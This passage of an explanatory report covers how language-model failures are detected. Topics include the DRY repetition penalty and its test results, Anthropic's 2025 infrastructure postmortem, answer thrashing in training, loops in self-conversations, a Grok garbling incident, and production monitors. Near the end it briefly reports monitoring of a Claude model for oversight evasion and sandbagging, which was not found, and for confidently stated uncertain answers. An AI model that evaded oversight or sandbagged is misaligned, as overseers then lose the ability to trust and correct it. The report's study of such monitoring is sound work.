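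Before each token, DRY looks for earlier places in the text that match the most recent tokens. If a candidate would extend a match of n tokens, DRY subtracts

λβⁿ⁻ᴸ

from its score, provided that n is at least L. The study used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. After "let me check again, let me check", the last three words match an earlier passage that continued with "again". If each word is one token and punctuation is ignored, the penalty on "again" is 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4, which cuts its odds to about a quarter. A match of ten tokens brings a penalty of about 70, which practically rules the token out.

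The growing penalty can overcome even a very confident loop. Gemma 4 E2B gave the next token of its Scorpius loop a probability of 0.99997, a log-odds lead of about 10.4 over all alternatives combined. A six-token match would reduce that probability only to about 95%, but a seven-token match would reduce it to about 6%, as long as DRY didn't penalise the alternatives too. DRY is in effect a detector that responds more strongly as the evidence grows, so a false alarm on a short match does little harm.

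The main test measured how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The placebo in the table changed token scores as often as DRY did, but without looking for repeats. N-gram blocking prevents any four-token sequence from occurring twice. The last two columns show accuracy on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics for the much larger Llama-3-70B.

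| Method | Tokens that extend a repeat | Loop-free length, tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% | 100 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Placebo | 12.1% | 88 | — | — |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 137 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 102 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 107 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

DRY cut repeated continuations by 47% with almost no loss of accuracy, and the placebo shows that random disturbance would not have done this. However, the main measure favours DRY because it counts the same event that DRY penalises. On loop-free length, DRY did only slightly better than no intervention, and the repetition penalty did best. Human judges gave some independent support for DRY. When they compared its output with untreated output, they preferred DRY's for avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and the untreated output in 7%, with the rest tied.

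The search for matches is cheap. It slowed a 3-billion-parameter model by 0.4% with 4,000 tokens of text and by 2.6% with 128,000.

DRY can still penalise repetition that belongs in the answer. It protects formatting by not matching text across "breakers" such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks. In a test on tables and dialogues, DRY penalised a necessary formatting token at 1.2% of steps with breakers and 28.4% without them. But DRY roughly halved repetition on prompts that called for refrains or repeated labels. None of the nine prompt groups consisted of long programs, where correct code may need to repeat a line exactly.

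The responses in the main test were at most 256 tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about loops that begin thousands of tokens into a chain of thought. Weidmann and colleagues also limit their claims to exact repetition. In the Volans list, a line break separates the entries and the number changes each time, so hardly any text before the name matches an earlier passage, and DRY would probably let the model write Volans 41 times.

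## What do failures in deployed models show?

The failures described so far came from the model itself. In a deployed system, faults in the hardware and software that run the model can also make its answers worse, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025 and affected some of Claude's answers.

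| Fault | Symptom | Models | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting: short requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | worse answers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Corruption: unsuitable tokens got a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Dropped tokens: the most probable token sometimes vanished from the candidates | no typical example published | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

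### How Anthropic found the faults

Users noticed the problems before any detector did. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting began.

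Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer gives full credit to a response with a stray Thai word in the middle if that answer is right.

The misrouting was probably even harder to measure because most requests were unaffected. At first, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the wrong servers lowered the success rate from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points, while a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Even in the worst hour, on 31 August, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop would have been about 3 points. Comparing the two types of server would have shown the full 20-point difference. A simpler check, comparing each request's logged length with its destination, could have exposed the error without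 using any answers.

The routing also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some people got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

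The postmortem doesn't explain why the long-input servers gave worse answers, so it is unclear whether a probe would have found anything unusual in the activations. The other two faults are more informative on this point.

### Why a probe can miss a fault in token selection

Anthropic's software dropped the tokens after the model had finished its computation. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, where mistakes do little harm. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's TPU chips, sometimes made the search return completely wrong results.

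An older workaround had hidden the search bug. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, because operations at different numerical precisions ranked different tokens first. For example, probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4003 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format that the models use, but remain distinct at 32 bits. Anthropic added a workaround for the symptom, then corrected the precision problem in August 2025 and removed the workaround, which exposed the search bug.

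The failure appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so replaying a user's prompt was an unreliable test.

After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "a" 0.03 and "located" 0.02. If the software loses "Paris", it rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, and the model may write "The capital of France is a". The activations behind these probabilities are the same with or without the fault, because the error happens later, so a probe that reads them gives the same score.

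The wrong token then becomes part of the input, so the next activations can differ. But the model may continue with "city called Paris", which makes the sentence correct again. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer would probably disturb the activations more. A probe could still detect it only at the next position, after the word was already in the text, and only if someone had trained the probe on such failures.

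The token probabilities show the dropped token immediately. With a probability of 0.03, "a" has a surprise of 5.1 bits, while the entropy at that step is only 0.33 bits. The sum log₂ p + H averages zero in normal sampling, which is why Ettifouri and colleagues found it useless for detecting loops, but it is well suited to detecting a fault in sampling. Here it is −4.7. An operator who averaged it over all the text from one server could notice even a rare fault. The calculation has to use the probabilities from before the faulty step and allow for settings such as temperature. At temperature 0 the check is simpler, because the chosen token should always be the most probable one.

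This check could fail on the corruption fault. If the software raised a Thai token's probability to 0.9 before the probability was recorded, the token's surprise would be only 0.15 bits and the model would appear confident. A program that looks for unexpected alphabets would still find the token, but would need an exception for translations and language lessons. Anthropic attributes the fault to a performance optimisation that caused an error during token generation, but doesn't say at which step. If the error came after the last layer, the activations would have been normal until the first wrong token entered the text.

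After rolling back the change, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use.

### A model that alternates between two answers

In training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls this "answer thrashing" and gives an example in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24 cm², but kept writing 48. It commented "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later blamed a demon. At the end, it derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer.

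The cause seems to have been a wrong answer key. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48, so it had apparently memorised that number, but its calculation gave 24. An automatic grader would have missed the failure because the faulty key listed 48 as correct. Anthropic noticed answer thrashing when it reviewed training transcripts, and often found it on problems with incorrect keys. A detector for it could therefore also help find errors in training data.

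Anthropic investigated the example with two methods that read activations. An attribution graph traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. Here it led from the answer "48" to a feature that promotes saying 48 and that was already active while the model processed the problem statement. An activation oracle uses a language model to describe activations in words. Its explanations of a token in the problem statement mentioned a classic geometry problem with 48 as the standard answer.

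The signal therefore existed before the model wrote its first word, early enough for a warning. But Anthropic examined it afterwards, to diagnose a failure that people had already found, and describes no live alarm based on it. This feature alone would not be enough for an alarm, because it should be just as active when the memorised answer is right, and the conflict arises only once the model has calculated a different answer. The published analysis covers one transcript and includes no comparison with healthy responses to similar problems.

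Several other features were active during the thrashing itself. Anthropic interprets one of them as representing panic and anxiety, and estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, not counting spurious activations. It was also active in many long chains of thought with no sign of distress in the text, so an alarm based on it would interrupt some ordinary reasoning. The system card doesn't report how often answer thrashing occurs, so readers can't calculate what share of these alarms would be correct.

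A feature linked to frustration was active in some of these episodes and also when the model was stuck in other ways. In one case, the model was trying to evaluate an integral I and arrived at

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) = π²/3 − π²/3 + I = I

which is true but says nothing about the value of I. The model then exclaimed that it had reached another tautology. This is close to a reasoning loop, since each new approach led back to the starting point, but the model also stated the problem openly in its text.

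The failure in the triangle example can also be detected from the text, but not by every rule. The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues built for Gemma 4 would miss it because the wording changes too much. A program that extracts each stated answer and counts the changes would find several in the published excerpt. Because a model normally changes its answer once when it corrects itself, the program would have to flag only outputs with more than one change.

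Anthropic did not observe this distressed kind of reasoning in ordinary use during pilot deployments and expects it to be rare outside training.

### Conversations that never end

A different kind of loop appeared when Anthropic had pairs of identical models talk freely for 30 turns, in 200 conversations per model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that 57% of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 and 66% of those between copies of Sonnet 4.6 ended in exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

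A rule that compares whole turns would easily catch a repeated emoji, but a detector would have to compare meanings to catch the circular discussion. Anthropic classified these endings from the transcripts and does not report testing a detector on them. The conversations had no task and no human participant, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Garbled answers from Grok

In August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot Grok received long passages of real words in a meaningless order. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, quotes the reply to a request for a PDF: "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another user found that the source links in an answer led to websites about reinforcement learning research.

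Users told TechCrunch that they first noticed the fault on the morning of Wednesday 19 August, in the version called Grok Lite. According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, complaints on Reddit had started earlier that week and stopped by Friday. The fault seemed to affect only the website, and reloading the page or opening a new chat usually helped. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault.

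The cause is unknown. Grok's account on X called the fault a "rare temporary generation glitch", but Gizmodo points out that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions. xAI did not reply to TechCrunch's request for comment, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*.

A loop detector would probably have missed the nonsense, because the text hardly repeats. Whisper's limit on average log-probability might have caught it if the fault was in how tokens were selected, since the chosen words would have had a low probability. But if the model's own calculations were wrong, it could have given nonsense a high probability. A small separate language model that scored the finished text would not share the fault, so it would give "your they and two" a very low probability in either case.

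Whether a detector could have given an early warning depends on where the nonsense began. TecnoAndroid describes answers that started sensibly and then collapsed, so a detector could have checked the sensible part for warning signs. The reply about the PDF was garbled from its first words, so a detector would have had only the prompt's activations to check beforehand.

### Monitors in live systems

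The loop checks in coding agents and Whisper's checks on its transcripts already run in deployed software, but they use text, tool calls or token probabilities, not activations.

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These could have caught the misrouting, which arose from how live traffic reached the servers. But they measure whether the service as a whole has become worse, and don't stop an individual response that is going wrong. The tests for unexpected characters are part of the deployment process, so they are meant to catch a faulty update before it spreads.

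Monitors for misuse or misconduct serve a different purpose from loop and hallucination detectors, even when they use the same techniques. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for example, are meant to detect misuse. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no malicious actions, attempts to evade oversight or sandbagging (deliberately poor performance). Anthropic also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, and slightly more hallucinated claims than with Opus 4.8. A false date given without intent to deceive is neither misuse nor misconduct, so a monitor for those is not designed to flag it. A company that already reads activations to detect misuse could run a loop or hallucination probe on the same activations with little extra computation, but it would have to train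 that probe on labelled loops or hallucinations and set a separate alarm threshold.
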